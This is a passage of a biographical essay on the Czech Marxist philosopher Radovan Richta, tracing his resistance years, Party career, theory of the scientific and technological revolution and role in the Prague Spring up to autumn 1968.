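# Radovan Richta: the career of a Czech Marxist philosopher, 1924–1983

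## Resistance, imprisonment and early Party career, 1924–1958

Radovan Richta (6 June 1924 – 21 July 1983) was a Czech Marxist philosopher and sociologist. He is best known for *Civilization at the Crossroads* (1966), produced by a large research team he led. The book examined what Richta called the scientific and technological revolution, in which science and automation replace simple human labour as the main source of production. It appeared in at least twelve languages, and its advice to loosen economic management was part of the reform thinking of the 1960s. In 1970, after a Soviet-led invasion had ended the reforms, Richta became director of a new Institute for Philosophy and Sociology. The authorities had abolished the older institutes in both fields and kept only some of their staff.

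Writers on Richta disagree about how to reconcile his roles as reformer and director. Michael Voříšek, in a 2018 encyclopedia entry given in English in Monoskop's *Radovan Richta*, calls his record in the Czech social sciences "ambiguous at best". In Voříšek's view, Richta helped to produce the best results of the 1960s and then took part in suppressing both the results and the people behind them. The economist Pavel Sirůček (2023), in *Nové čtení Radovana Richty* (A New Reading of Radovan Richta), presents him as a visionary of left-wing humanism who is still worth reading. Sirůček gives a much fuller account of the early life, but it needs some care because he describes his own view as subjective and ideological and relies on the memories of Richta's colleagues, which he concedes may not be impartial. Richta's son Karel, who read the manuscript, told him that parts of the family's history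 would probably remain unclear, since most of the people involved were dead and had not wanted to talk about everything while they were alive.

### Czechoslovakia from occupation to normalization

Germany occupied the Czech lands in March 1939, six months after Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Hitler take the border regions. The occupiers closed the Czech universities that November and later conscripted young people for war work. After liberation in 1945, the Communist Party of Czechoslovakia (KSČ) governed in coalition with other parties. In February 1948 it seized a monopoly of power, which it kept until 1989. The Czech Government's *Some of Us* (2008) commemorates the seizure as the Communist Coup.

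Communist rule was harshest in its first years. Stalin's death in 1953 and Khrushchev's denunciation of him in 1956 allowed critics inside the Party to speak somewhat more freely, and by 1968 they had a sympathetic leader in Alexander Dubček. His period of reform, known as the Prague Spring, lasted until Soviet-led armies invaded in August 1968. The regime then restored strict Party control and purged staff in offices, universities and research institutes, a process it called "normalization".

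Richta spent most of his working life at the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences (ČSAV), one of the bodies that the Party supervised most closely. The Academy, a state research organisation founded in 1952, ran its own institutes outside the universities. Philosophy had a special place there because the Party based its claim to rule on a philosophical doctrine.

### Předvoj and Terezín

Richta grew up in Smíchov, a district of Prague, where his father was a railway clerk. He attended the local grammar school from 1935 to 1943 and passed his leaving examination with distinction. He could not go on to university, and the occupation authorities sent him to the Avia factory at Čakovice, on the edge of the city, as an office and technical assistant. According to Sirůček, he got to know the life of factory workers there, and he read whatever underground Marxist literature he could find.

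He also joined Předvoj ("Vanguard"), an underground group of young left-wing opponents of the occupation that friends and fellow pupils from his school had helped to found. The writer Alena Wagnerová, who tracked down surviving members in the 1960s, described the group in an interview with the cultural fortnightly A2 (2020). She names Karel Hiršl, Václav Dobiáš and Jiří Staněk as its initiators. They belonged to the first generation to grow up in the democratic republic, and they saw Munich as a moral collapse of the West. Marxism attracted them as a set of values that joined thought to action. They discovered it through socialist literature and, in Hiršl's case, a book on Christianity and communism by the Scottish thinker John Macmurray. The KSČ played little part in this. Other members had come from the pre-war socialist youth movement. One of them, Kamil Zoufalý, already knew the *Communist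 Manifesto* well and remembered being embarrassed by how earnestly the newcomers discussed it.

In an interview published as Zumr and Kunešová's *O Karlu Kosíkovi a nejen o něm* (On Karel Kosík and Not Only Him, 2015), Josef Zumr, a philosopher who later worked at the Academy, lists the group's activities as leaflets, intelligence gathering and help for prisoners' families. An illegal magazine, also called *Předvoj*, appeared from the spring of 1944 until October. It was a training paper for people already in the resistance, and distributors had to keep track of every copy and collect it after reading. Sirůček credits Richta with helping to get it printed but does not name him as one of its writers.

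The extracts that A2 reprinted come from Předvoj, a group loyal to the Soviet Union that nonetheless expected Czechs to make their own revolution. An article of May 1944 rejects the idea that the Red Army would bring a new social order into the country on its bayonets. Another, from April, blames Czech businesses and officials for the failures of the pre-war state in Slovakia and defends the Slovaks' right to self-determination, including secession. An extract from June quotes Stalin respectfully. Wagnerová regards the organisation as a source of the later reform communists and says that dogmatic Party functionaries already found it awkward during the war. Her description of the milieu is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what Richta himself believed. The philosopher Karel Kosík, who also belonged to Předvoj, lost his post under normalization, whereas Richta was made a director.

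The Gestapo arrested Richta on 22 October 1944 and held him in Pankrác prison in Prague, then in the Small Fortress at Terezín, the Gestapo prison next to the Jewish ghetto. There he caught typhus and had several lung diseases. These left him with chronic tuberculosis and, later in life, an immune disorder, and his poor health shaped his whole career.

On 1 May 1945 the Swiss Red Cross, with German permission, evacuated Richta and some of the other gravely ill prisoners. The next day the Germans executed a number of his Předvoj comrades without trial. Radio Prague International's *Terezín commemorates victims of last Gestapo execution* (2008) reports 51 dead, from various resistance groups, and calls it the largest execution in Terezín's history. Zumr, speaking from memory seventy years later, places it in the last two days of the war, several days after Sirůček's date of 2 May.

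Jan Smíšek, a friend and colleague, believed that this one day's difference explained the rest of Richta's life. In a 1997 essay quoted by Sirůček, Smíšek describes Richta's suffering at having survived when others had not. He thought Richta could escape the trauma only by devoting himself to work for other people. This is a friend's interpretation, published fourteen years after Richta's death. It may well explain how hard Richta worked, often from a hospital bed. It explains much less about the direction of his work, since Kosík also escaped the execution by chance and drew different political conclusions.

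Radim Valenčík, who wrote the preface to Sirůček's book, gives a less credible account of the rescue. He writes that Richta left Terezín just before he was due to be executed and went to a sanatorium in Switzerland. There he supposedly studied the *Grundrisse*, the manuscripts of 1857–58 in which Marx considers what happens when science replaces labour as the source of wealth. The *Grundrisse* did become central to Richta's thinking, but Valenčík cites no evidence for the story. Sirůček's account of the rescue mentions the Swiss Red Cross but no stay in Switzerland, and Richta was a student in Prague before the end of the year. The *Grundrisse* would also have been hard to find. Its first edition was published in Moscow during the war and barely reached Western Europe, and the German text that Richta cited in the 1960s dates from 1953. Without a letter or a medical record to support it, the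 story remains an anecdote. The claim that he was about to be executed is also unproven, because the dates make it possible but do not show that the Gestapo had selected him for execution.

### Student, journalist and official

Richta joined the KSČ after the liberation and studied in both the arts and science faculties of Charles University in Prague from 1945 to 1949. Zumr, who enrolled in 1947, recalls an easy-going system that still followed mid-nineteenth-century rules. Students chose their own lectures, and nobody asked what they did between enrolment and the final examinations. The reform of 1948–49 introduced compulsory study groups and general supervision. Richta therefore spent most of his university years under the freer system, but Zumr and Kunešová record that the communists were already the strongest and most sharply defined political group in the arts faculty.

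Richta was active in the university students' union and spoke at meetings. In 1949, at about twenty-five, he received the Order of 25 February, named after the date of the Communist victory the year before. In 1950 he married a friend from Předvoj who had also been imprisoned in Pankrác and Terezín and who later became a historian. Voříšek counts him among the young intellectuals who helped build the new regime's institutions, and Sirůček, though sympathetic to him, says the same in almost the same words.

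Sirůček and Voříšek differ on the details of Richta's posts. Sirůček has him as science editor of the Party weekly *Tvorba* from 1949 to 1953, while Voříšek's entry on Monoskop has him as its deputy editor-in-chief from 1949 to 1954. The difference matters because these were the years of the show trials, and a deputy editor would have shared responsibility for the political line of the whole paper, not just the science pages. Sirůček refers to four articles that Richta wrote between 1949 and 1951, but these don't settle which post he held. Both accounts put him on the editorial board of the Party daily *Rudé právo*. Sirůček dates this to 1952–53, overlapping with *Tvorba*, while Voříšek places it afterwards.

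In 1953–54 Richta ran a ministry's department of Marxism-Leninism, a subject every university student had to take. Sirůček calls the ministry the Ministry of Higher Education, and Voříšek calls it the Ministry of Education. Both could be right, because Czechoslovakia had a separate ministry for universities for only part of 1953. Sirůček also reports that in the same years Richta sat on a state commission for setting up the Academy of Sciences. The date is odd because the Academy had existed since 1952, but perhaps the commission was still organising the Academy's institutes.

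Richta joined the Academy in 1954 as a researcher in its philosophy department, the Cabinet for Philosophy, which became the Philosophical Institute in 1957. He was thirty and had spent five years in Party journalism and administration. According to Zumr, who had arrived in 1953, the department answered to the Academy, which funded it and expected results. It also answered to the Party's Central Committee, which assigned an official to attend its meetings and report back, an arrangement that was rare elsewhere in the Academy. Every researcher had to be a Party member. The one exception Zumr names is the philosopher Jan Patočka, whom colleagues managed to bring in around 1958 to look after translations of the classics. Zumr and Kunešová record that members argued quite freely among themselves about current politics and the meaning of Marxism, although some passed on what they heard. Zumr was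 a close friend of Kosík's and belonged to the critical circle, so he describes the department from that perspective.

### The writings against Masaryk

Richta's first scholarly subject was Tomáš Garrigue Masaryk (1850–1937), the philosopher and sociologist who led the movement for Czechoslovak independence and served as the country's first president from 1918 to 1935. In *The Czech Question* (1895), Masaryk argued that the meaning of Czech history lay in a humanist ideal that ran from the religious reformers of the fifteenth century to the national revival of the nineteenth. In *The Social Question* (1898), he criticised Marxism at length and argued for gradual, moral reform instead of revolution. Many Czechs identified him with the democratic republic, which the Communist Party had replaced with its own rule, so in the early 1950s the Party turned on him openly. In 1953 a state publisher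 issued a volume of documents intended to show that his policies had been hostile to the people and the nation.

In the same year Richta took his doctorate with a dissertation called *The Czech Question and Masaryk's Cosmopolitan Philosophy*. In the Stalinist campaigns of the time, "cosmopolitan" was a political charge, meaning someone who had no loyalty to his own people and served Western interests. Richta applied it to Masaryk, whom most Czechs regarded as the founder of their state. Both the subject and the verdict were orthodox for an official in charge of Marxism-Leninism at a ministry.

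Richta returned to Masaryk in April 1958, at a national conference on the history of Czech philosophy in Liblice, north of Prague. His paper, "On the Essence of the Sociological and Philosophical System of 'Masarykism'", takes up about thirty-five pages of the proceedings. Lubomír Nový, a philosopher who published on Masaryk in 1962, summarised and assessed it, and Sirůček reproduces his remarks. Zdeněk Nejedlý, the historian and Communist minister who had become the Academy's first president, had judged Masaryk a "politician of crisis". Richta started from this judgement and went further, treating Masaryk as the leading Czech representative of bourgeois reformism, the promise of gradual improvement under capitalism. He classed that reformism as a form of imperialist ideology, with "imperialism" in Lenin's sense of the late stage of capitalism in which monopolies dominate.

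Richta also differed from Nejedlý in method. Nejedlý wrote as a historian and asked what place Masaryk had held in the Czech society of his day, while Richta wrote as a historian of ideas and was more interested in how Masaryk's opinions followed the general development of bourgeois thought. He divided that development into two periods, before and after the beginning of imperialism. He found a matching break in Masaryk's work at *The Social Question*, the book in which Masaryk confronted Marx, and held that Masaryk's philosophy changed its function with that book.

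Nový called the paper a valuable attempt at a rational account of Masaryk's philosophy because Richta tried to explain why Masaryk borrowed from such different sources and how the parts of his thought fit together. A pamphlet could have skipped both and quoted only Masaryk's worst sentences. But Nový was writing under the same regime, and he described Richta's harsher verdict as in keeping with a new stage in the criticism of Masaryk, without disputing it. His praise was for the analysis, and the conclusion was the one the Party required. Richta's scholarship had probably improved between 1953, when he was a ministry official, and 1958, when he spoke at the conference, but there is no sign that he had changed his mind about Masaryk.

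The paper also does not prove that Richta stood with the dogmatists at the Academy, since one of the two editors of the proceedings was Kosík, who was about to become a target himself. Later in 1958, according to Zumr, the Party leadership adopted a resolution complaining that bourgeois and hostile views were getting into philosophy. The charge was revisionism, the Party's term for Marxist departures from its official doctrine. Critics accused Kosík of sliding back from Marx to Hegel in an article on social classes, and his colleague Ladislav Tondl of a positivist deviation. The resolution ordered researchers out of their institutes for a time so that contact with the working class would improve their ideas. Richta's tuberculosis had grown worse, and from 1958 until 1964 he was often a patient in the sanatorium at Dobříš, south-west of Prague.

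## The 1963 pamphlets and the research team, 1958–1967

At Dobříš, Richta turned his sickroom into a study and library. Alois Hoch, an engineer and librarian who translated from five languages, compiled lists and digests of new literature for him, which Antonín Hodek, an engineer who had become a professor of Marxism, passed on. The economist František Kutta, later a member of Richta's team, remembered that the doctors tried to make Richta work less but eventually gave up because they thought the work might be helping him. Sirůček, who gathers these accounts, also repeats a joke from the tuberculosis wards that anyone who wanted to get well should study Marxism, because it had cured Richta.

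By the end of the 1950s, Richta had moved from Masaryk to automation. Social scientists were under pressure to change. Sommer (2016), in *Scientists of the world, unite!*, describes how the Stalinist regime had treated their disciplines as part of the daily work of building socialism. In the second half of the decade, critics accused them of professional incompetence and too much propaganda, and called for more serious analysis. The criticism fitted Richta's early career fairly well, since he had come to the Academy from Party journalism and a ministry.

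Richta published two short books in 1963, *Man and Technology in the Revolution of Our Day* (85 pages) and *Communism and the Transformations of Human Life* (54 pages). Readers called them the blue and the red pamphlet after their covers. They appeared during an economic crisis. The third five-year plan had collapsed at the end of 1962, and industrial output was stagnating. The historian Pavel Kolář, whom Sirůček quotes, thinks the Party needed a new story to justify its rule and that Richta promptly supplied one. Kolář's view may explain why the pamphlets were welcomed, but it explains less convincingly why Richta wrote them. He had taken up the subject before the crisis, and the red pamphlet began as a piece on communism that he had promised to *Rudé právo* before he entered the sanatorium.

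### *Man and Technology in the Revolution of Our Day*

Richta opens the blue pamphlet by asking whether modern technology weighs people down or gives them wings. Each of the six chapter titles is a question, and the pamphlet ends with another. Richta's friend Jan Smíšek compared the form to Engels's first draft of the *Communist Manifesto*, which also consisted of questions and answers. The questions make the pamphlet seem more open than it is, since Richta answers most of them firmly.

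In the first pamphlet, "Do we understand the revolution we are causing?", Richta begins with the factory, where machines set the pace and workers fill the gaps between them. Whoever owns the machinery controls the workers through it. Socialism takes the factory away from its owner but leaves the assembly line and the worker's job on it unchanged. Richta concedes that socialism could at first change only the social setting of technology. This was a considerable admission in a country whose constitution had declared the victory of socialism in 1960.

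Richta expected automation to change the nature of work. Mechanisation gives the heavy or skilled part of a task to a machine but leaves someone to feed and watch it. Full automation takes over the feeding and watching too. People then move from inside production to a place beside it, an image from Marx's *Grundrisse*, and become its controllers and designers. Richta refused to call this change a second industrial revolution because he expected it to release people from the simple, repetitive labour that the first had drawn masses of them into.

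Sirůček credits the term "scientific and technological revolution" to the physicist J. D. Bernal, and notes that the Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin used it in a speech in July 1955. The East German writer Kurt Teßmann published a book on the subject in 1962. Richta's contribution was to join the idea to Marx's account of labour and to measure the change by the worker's place in production.

In the second chapter, "Should we be frightened of our own shadow?", Richta tells communists who distrusted automation as "Americanism" that the gleaming technology of the West is only a distorted shadow thrown ahead by their own revolution. In the third, he asks whether a communist has the right to sleep through technical progress. In Marxist theory the productive forces are everything a society produces with, including tools, materials and human labour. Richta argues that the new revolution changes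 all of them at once and that science becomes the most powerful of them. He then asks the Party how socialist countries could overtake capitalist ones in productivity without first overtaking them in science.

The next two chapters deal with alienation, Marx's term for the condition in which people's own work becomes a power over them. Richta holds that ending exploitation removes the cause of alienation but not its effects, because the old kind of factory still determines what people do all day. He warns that replacing such work will be slow and difficult. But he denies that technology is hostile to human beings, and writes that people under socialism are stifled by having too little of it. Sirůček reasonably calls this passage techno-optimism. Richta argues well that poor equipment makes work miserable, but this doesn't show that better equipment would make people free.

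The last chapter, "What is one person to another?", applies the argument to morality. According to Richta, some people in every class society could develop their abilities only at the expense of others, because there was never enough for everyone. Technology already gave, or could give, a person about twelve times the productive power of unaided labour. With enough of it, each person's development could assist everyone else's. Richta concluded that communism was ultimately a task for production, and that a communist who neglected technology was neglecting the revolution. The book closes by asking, "Are we behaving as revolutionaries?" Sommer adapted the question for the title of his 2017 article on Richta and reform communism, *Are we still behaving as revolutionaries?*

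### *Communism and the Transformations of Human Life*

In the red pamphlet, Richta describes the life this technology is supposed to make possible. He argues that workers under capitalism go round in a circle. They work to earn a living, and outside work they recover enough strength to go back. They end where they began, and only capital has grown. Socialism ends exploitation, but much of the circle remains because most jobs still consist of simple labour that nobody would do for its own sake.

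Richta finds the way out in what Marx called the "economy of time". He proposes to measure a society's wealth by the time it frees for people to develop their abilities, at work as well as outside it, which Marx called "disposable time" in the *Grundrisse*. Automation saves labour, the saved hours go into education and creative work, and better-educated people find further ways to save labour. Past a certain point, developing people becomes the most efficient way of developing production. The humanist and economic aims therefore coincide, which Richta needs because he distrusts any humanism that depends on goodwill alone.

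Richta concludes that people would study all their lives and no longer stay in one occupation from youth to retirement. Work would become a need in itself, and people would find happiness in changing the world rather than resting from it. This assumes that nearly everyone can develop in this way and will want to, but he offers little evidence for it beyond the classics of Marxism and some model Soviet workers. Sirůček finds the pamphlet more agitational than its companion and has trouble distinguishing vision from communist utopia in it.

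Smíšek remembered the two pamphlets as an "intellectual bomb" for people shaken by the revelations about Stalin. To a later reader they look quite orthodox. Richta quotes Lenin and Party documents throughout, and in the blue pamphlet he still refers to Stalin. His criticism of existing socialism is real, but he makes it as a believer who wants the Party to finish what it has begun. He was not a liberal at this point, which matters for any comparison with his later years as director.

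### Could only socialism complete the change?

Richta's theory depends on the claim that capitalism can begin the scientific and technological revolution but only a society moving towards communism can complete it. He gives two main reasons. The first is that capital relies on wage labour, so when machines replace workers in one industry, capitalists move those workers to simple work in another. The second is that a socialist economy can count labour saved anywhere as a gain for everyone, and so has a motive to automate fully and educate the whole population.

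Neither reason is strong enough. The first shows, at most, that owners have no interest in abolishing wage labour altogether. They can still profit from automation, research and skilled staff. Richta's team acknowledged in its 1966 report that Western economists were already writing about "human capital" and that many discoveries and technical advances had appeared first in capitalist countries. The second concerns what socialist planners could do, but the team itself severely criticised their actual record. In Kutta's summary, the system encouraged enterprises to keep unskilled workers they did not need and wasted people's abilities on a large scale.

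Richta's theory is hard to test because he could always dismiss Western counterexamples as a deformed version of real automation. To his credit, he wrote in the report that practice would have to prove the thesis, and that socialism faced its greatest historical trial. Sirůček, who shares many of his hopes, concludes that socialism failed by this standard, since capitalist economies adapted better to new technology. He adds in mitigation that the Soviet bloc had let its rival set the rules of the contest.

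Whether Richta was right that only communism can complete the change also depends on what "complete" means. If it means growth driven by science and automation, he has been proved wrong. If it means a society in which creative work is everyone's first need, no country has completed the change, and his claim is close to a definition of communism.

### The Party's commission and the team

Richta returned to the Philosophical Institute around the turn of 1964–65. In 1965 the ideological commission of the Party's Central Committee and the presidium of the Academy set up a large study of the scientific and technological revolution, and the institute put him in charge. The Party wanted a short expert paper on the ideological questions raised by new technology. Richta's group decided that the subject needed a general theory, and then persuaded its sponsors. It prepared its report for the 13th Party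 Congress in 1966, and the publishing house Svoboda released the report that year under the title *Civilization at the Crossroads*.

Historians have argued about how far the Party ordered the book. Kolář maintains that the Central Committee commissioned it, but the sociologist Miloš Havelka rejects that description. Voříšek writes in his Monoskop entry that the Central Committee instigated the team's formation. Sirůček considers the dispute hair-splitting, and the chronology largely supports him. The Party asked for a report in 1965, but Richta had published its central ideas two years earlier. Kutta recalls that the core of the future team had already discussed a draft of the blue pamphlet at the Prague School of Economics. The Party also did not need to be persuaded of the subject's importance, because the Soviet Party programme of 1961 had already announced that science would become a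 productive force.

The first two editions list 28 authors and the third lists 61. They included philosophers, economists, sociologists, psychologists, educationists, doctors and specialists in architecture, and they drew on 23 background studies. The sociologist Jindřich Filipec was Richta's closest collaborator. Kutta describes free discussion as the team's basic method and says it kept academic bureaucrats away. Richta usually wrote the final text himself. The team therefore supplied the book's evidence, but the argument and wording are largely Richta's, so it is fair to hold him responsible for its claims.

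### What the report recommended

The team concluded that Czechoslovakia had grown by building more factories and putting more people into them, which economists call extensive growth. By the end of the 1950s it had run short of spare labour and easy gains. Richta believed that every industrial economy reaches a point, his "nodal line of growth", beyond which money spent on research, education and health produces more than money spent on another plant. Science then has to advance faster than technology, and technology faster than industry. This meant reversing the priorities of planners, who had learned to put the output of machinery and raw materials first.

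Fourteen groups of recommendations followed. The most urgent was to introduce the new system of economic management as quickly as possible, because the team saw the lack of economic incentives as the main obstacle to progress. Central authorities would stop issuing detailed orders and instead guide enterprises through general rules, including economic and legal ones, that left room for initiative. The team also wanted wider differences in pay to reward skill and enterprise. Scientific advisers would work with every governing body, and independent experts would review each major decision.

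The team also proposed moving people out of simple manual and clerical jobs into services, research, schools and health care. It wanted general secondary education for the young and further study throughout adult life. It expected better transport, shops and services to cut the hours people lost to errands and, in the long run, roughly triple their free time. The team called for scientific standards for air, water and working conditions, and warned that partial automation can increase simple auxiliary work. Both points correct the blue pamphlet's cheerful view of technology.

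The team was politically cautious. It told the Party to rebuild its working methods and look beyond class struggle, but it took the Party's leading role for granted. In the third edition, whose preface dates from spring 1968, the team dropped the Party's name from the sentence calling for richer forms of leadership. Sirůček, who sees ownership as the core of Marxism, complains that Richta called for far-reaching reforms without mentioning any change in ownership.

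Dozens of tables accompany the text, comparing countries on matters such as computers, energy, skills and research spending. Voříšek rightly considers the attempt to compare socialist and capitalist countries systematically unusual for its time. The comparisons varied in quality. To show that socialism gave science more influence, Richta cited an article in the American journal *Science*, which reported that scientists and technicians made up 25 per cent of the deputies in the Supreme Soviet in 1960, against 3 per cent of the US House of Representatives. A reviewer, J. Knudsen, praised the statistics in general but objected to daring comparisons between poorly defined groups, including this one. More fundamentally, Soviet deputies stood unopposed and approved what the leadership put before them, so their professions are very weak evidence of who held power.

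### Four teams of reformers

Three other research teams worked on reform in the same decade. Ota Šik, director of the Academy's Institute of Economics, led the work on planning and argued for giving the market a larger role in it. The sociologist Pavel Machonin and his colleagues at Charles University used surveys to study social stratification in Czechoslovakia. Zdeněk Mlynář, of the Academy's Institute of State and Law, headed a team on the political system from 1967 and came to think that a plurality of political forces was necessary.

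Richta's programme overlapped most with Šik's. His report supported the economic reform, and one of his deputies, the economist Bedřich Levčík, also belonged to Šik's circle. But Kutta joined Richta because he disliked Šik's plans for the market and wanted to keep central planning. Relations with Mlynář's team were cooler. The sociologist Jiří Musil, who remembered the teams' meetings, spoke of some tension between it and Richta's team, while the economists and political scientists backed each other.

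Voříšek judges that Richta's study proposed less radical measures on social structure than Machonin's team did. He doesn't list the measures, but the two approaches clearly differed. Machonin treated socialist society as a set of strata with conflicting interests, which implied that politics would have to deal with those conflicts in the present. Richta acknowledged tension between experts and other workers, but he expected it to fade over decades as automation removed simple jobs and education turned everyone into an expert. In the meantime, he thought wider pay differences would help. Because the Party claimed to represent all working people, it could accept Richta's view far more easily than the idea that its citizens had conflicting interests.

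The economist Zdislav Šulc makes a similar point about the theory as a whole. He recalls that the leadership put up little resistance to Richta because an emphasis on technical progress did not confront its ideologists with demands for deeper changes to the system. Šulc somewhat overstates the case, since Richta's proposals on management did threaten some officials. Still, of the four programmes, Richta's required the Party to give up the least. Mlynář nevertheless thought highly of it. In 1975, when he had good reason to resent Richta's conduct after the invasion, he wrote that *Civilization at the Crossroads* had strongly influenced research across the social sciences, including his own field.

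### A success at home and abroad

Official approval came quickly. In May 1966 the presidium of the Central Committee commended Richta and his team, and the ideological commission praised the report's originality and its Marxist standpoint. That summer the Academy's leadership approved further research for another five to seven years. In 1967 Richta received the Klement Gottwald State Prize for his writings and for leading the team.

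The report also interested the public. The three Czech editions that Svoboda published between 1966 and 1969 totalled 68,000 copies, when volumes of Marx and Engels had print runs of around 10,000. Architects used the report's ideas on the human environment in Etarea, a design for a city of 135,000 people south of Prague with automated services and plenty of green space. Czechoslovakia showed a model of it at the 1967 world exhibition in Montreal, but the city was never built.

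Sirůček has traced translations of the book into twelve languages. A Slovak edition came out in 1966, and German, Italian and Hungarian editions followed in 1968. According to the list on Monoskop, the other eight date from 1969 or later, starting with English and French, followed by Romanian, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Serbo-Croatian and, in 1976, Greek. One reviewer of the English edition admired the book as an elegant statement of socialist humanism, but a reviewer of the Spanish edition called it "utopian Marxism" and saw a danger of rule by technicians.

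## Richta in the Prague Spring and after the invasion, 1968–1970

Richta was forty-three when Alexander Dubček became Party leader in January 1968. The old leadership had praised his report and many reformers admired it, so he could join the new course without breaking with the Party's recent past. The history magazine *Tajemství české minulosti* (2019) puts him first in its list of the most important reform intellectuals in the Party, ahead of Kosík and the novelist Milan Kundera. He was already used to working near the centre of power as an adviser to the Party, and in 1968 he helped write its programme. Sommer and Hoppe, in *How the "Richta Team" Was Born*, treat his team as a case study in how closely experts and political decision-makers worked together in the 1960s.

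### Director of the Philosophical Institute

The main account of Richta's appointment as director comes from a participant, Zumr (2019), in *O sjezdu, který byl a nebyl* (On a Congress That Did and Did Not Take Place). The Party secretariat chose the institute's director, and the Academy had a say only in scientific matters. The director was still Vladimír Ruml, whom the Party had installed after its campaign against revisionism to keep the institute in line. Early in 1968, leadership changes left the secretariat unable to act, so the senior researchers met unofficially to find a successor. Kosík, Patočka and the philosopher Robert Kalivoda declined to stand, for personal reasons. The researchers then recommended Richta, who was already working closely with Dubček and his circle.

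Zumr calls Richta's political line "centrist", in quotation marks. He says his colleagues proposed him as deputy director to balance it and to speak for the more radical staff. He took up the post on 1 April 1968. Richta was formally appointed later, and even then he was so busy with high politics that he gave the institute almost no attention. Zumr ran it and had to give up most of his journalism. When a delegation of Soviet philosophers came to Liblice in May, Zumr invited its leader home to dinner. They made a gentlemen's agreement that the guests would not call their hosts revisionists and the hosts would not call their guests dogmatists. Another visitor, Bonifaty Kedrov, later edited a book with Richta.

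Zumr was writing half a century later, about a man who had since taken the other side. *Československá akademie věd 1969-1972* (Míšková, Barvíková and Šmidák 1998), a history of the Academy under normalization, warns that witnesses to this period often exaggerate their own part or excuse their lapses. The word "centrist" may partly reflect hindsight. Still, colleagues are unlikely to have wanted a counterweight unless they saw a difference between the two men at the time. Zumr also has no obvious reason to exaggerate Richta's closeness to Dubček.

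On 17 April the Academy elected Richta a corresponding member, the rank below full academician, and made Ota Šik a full academician. The assembly also endorsed the reforms and demanded that scientists, not politicians, make decisions about science. According to Míšková and colleagues, the Party members in the Academy's leadership had asked Dubček in February to stop submitting the list of candidates to the Party for approval. Richta's election was therefore an honour from a reforming Academy, though as a prizewinner with powerful friends he would have been a safe choice under either system.

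### The Long-Term Programme

Dubček's leadership was under attack from its allies abroad and hoped that a Party congress would strengthen its position by approving the reforms. It also wanted the congress to adopt the Party's first Long-Term Programme. A commission of specialists and political workers drafted the programme, which was to describe the best socialist form of every area of national life.

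The congress minutes list 35 authors. Richta comes first, followed by Bedřich Levčík, a deputy from his research team. The rest, including Kalivoda and Zumr, are in alphabetical order. This order strongly suggests that Richta and Levčík led the work, although it doesn't show who wrote which part. The list is firmer evidence than Zumr's recollections because the minutes appeared in Vienna in 1970 and anyone can check it.

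Zumr drafted a passage on national history and culture, and the commission used part of it. The draft describes the goal as a socially just, free and sovereign society based on the greatest possible freedom of the individual. It also honours Masaryk both as one of the country's great statesmen and as one of the thinkers behind its national programmes. Ten years earlier Richta had classed Masaryk's thought as imperialist ideology. Because Zumr wrote the draft, it doesn't show that Richta had changed his mind, but Richta now headed a group in which a Party philosopher could propose such a tribute.

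The congress met secretly in occupied Prague at the end of August and adopted the programme. Zumr recalls that the "normalized" leadership later declared the congress invalid and treated it as if it had never taken place. The programme, Richta's most important political text of 1968, thus lost its official standing, and his leading role in writing it became a liability.

### "Before the Decision"

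Richta's team also published a manifesto in 1968, *Před rozhodnutím* (Before the Decision), subtitled "For a New Czechoslovak Model of Socialism". Sirůček quotes its closing lines from issue 191 of a periodical. If the periodical was a daily, that issue would have appeared in July or early August, weeks before the invasion.

In the closing lines the team said communists should defend the free socialist development of society and the individual against tutelage and arbitrary power, and self-governing democracy against domineering command from above. It wanted enterprise instead of mediocrity, scientific reason instead of bureaucratic stupidity, and communism as a humanist movement instead of narrow party-mindedness. It also called for an end to the waste of national and human resources. Communists had to do all this "consistently and in time".

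The tone is much sharper than in the 1966 report and the attack on arbitrary power is more political, though some of the demands are similar. The team still expected communists to carry out the change, and its last demand was for socialist development against both "conservatism and capitulation". "Capitulation" probably meant giving up socialism. If so, the team was opposing people on both sides of it, which would fit Zumr's description of Richta as a centrist. The closing lines don't specify how much power the Party would have to give up, because "self-governing democracy" could mean anything from elected factory councils to free elections.

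In his preface to Sirůček's book, Valenčík cites the manifesto as an example of the team's political courage. The manifesto was outspoken, but publishing it in the summer of 1968 took less courage than defending it a year later would have.

### Who coined "socialism with a human face"?

Popular accounts often credit Richta with coining "socialism with a human face", the best-known slogan of the Prague Spring, but they tend not to cite a text or a date. The earliest evidence that he coined it is indirect. Richta subtitled his red pamphlet of 1963 "On the Nature of the Humanism of Our Time", and in 1968 his team called communism a humanist movement. He clearly cared about the idea behind the slogan, but Kosík and many other Marxists of the decade did too, so this evidence does not establish that he coined the phrase.

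Even the manifesto's "new model" of socialism was not unique to Richta's team. According to a conference paper by Maier, Zdislav Šulc wrote in *Rudé právo* on 13 April 1968 that the Party's new Action Programme was the starting point for a new model of socialist society. Reformers were evidently sharing a vocabulary by then, so it is risky to attribute any of their phrases to one author on grounds of style.

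Dubček himself is the usual alternative to Richta as the phrase's originator. Siegelbaum, in *The Soviet-led Intervention in Czechoslovakia*, calls it the slogan that Dubček advanced to popularise the reforms. DW's *Prague Spring recalled 50 years later* also credits him with giving the programme its catchy name, and quotes the historian Jan Adamec, who considers the phrase a good example of political marketing. Neither attribution rules Richta out, because politicians often use their advisers' words, and Richta was close enough to Dubček to have suggested the phrase.

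However, more detailed accounts of Richta show little sign of the claim. Voříšek's entry on Monoskop covers his career and ideas in detail but never mentions the slogan. Míšková and colleagues use it for the reform movement as a whole, without connecting it to their biographical note on Richta. The case that he coined it is therefore weak, though not impossible. A good case would need a dated draft or testimony from someone in Dubček's office. On present evidence, Dubček made the phrase famous, but its author is unknown.

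### From the invasion to the Academy's presidium

Soviet-led troops occupied the Academy's headquarters within hours of the invasion on 21 August. Its leaders moved to a chemistry institute and sent protests around the world. On 6 September the communists among the Academy's Prague members agreed to keep supporting the reforms and to defend colleagues under attack, including Šik. Richta had belonged to this group since his election in April, but Míšková and colleagues don't report who attended. On 22 October the Academy adopted its own programme, which called for free research and elected management. For several months, then, scholars who stayed loyal to the reforms had support within the Academy.

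Richta's publications from that autumn don't show how he reacted to the invasion. His article (Richta 1968) in *Vědeckotechnická revoluce a alternativy moderní civilizace* (The Scientific and Technological Revolution and the Alternatives of Modern Civilization) came out on 1 October, but he had based it on a talk given in April. From October to December, Czech television broadcast a six-part series about *Civilization at the Crossroads*, with Richta in three of the episodes, but the series dated from 1967.

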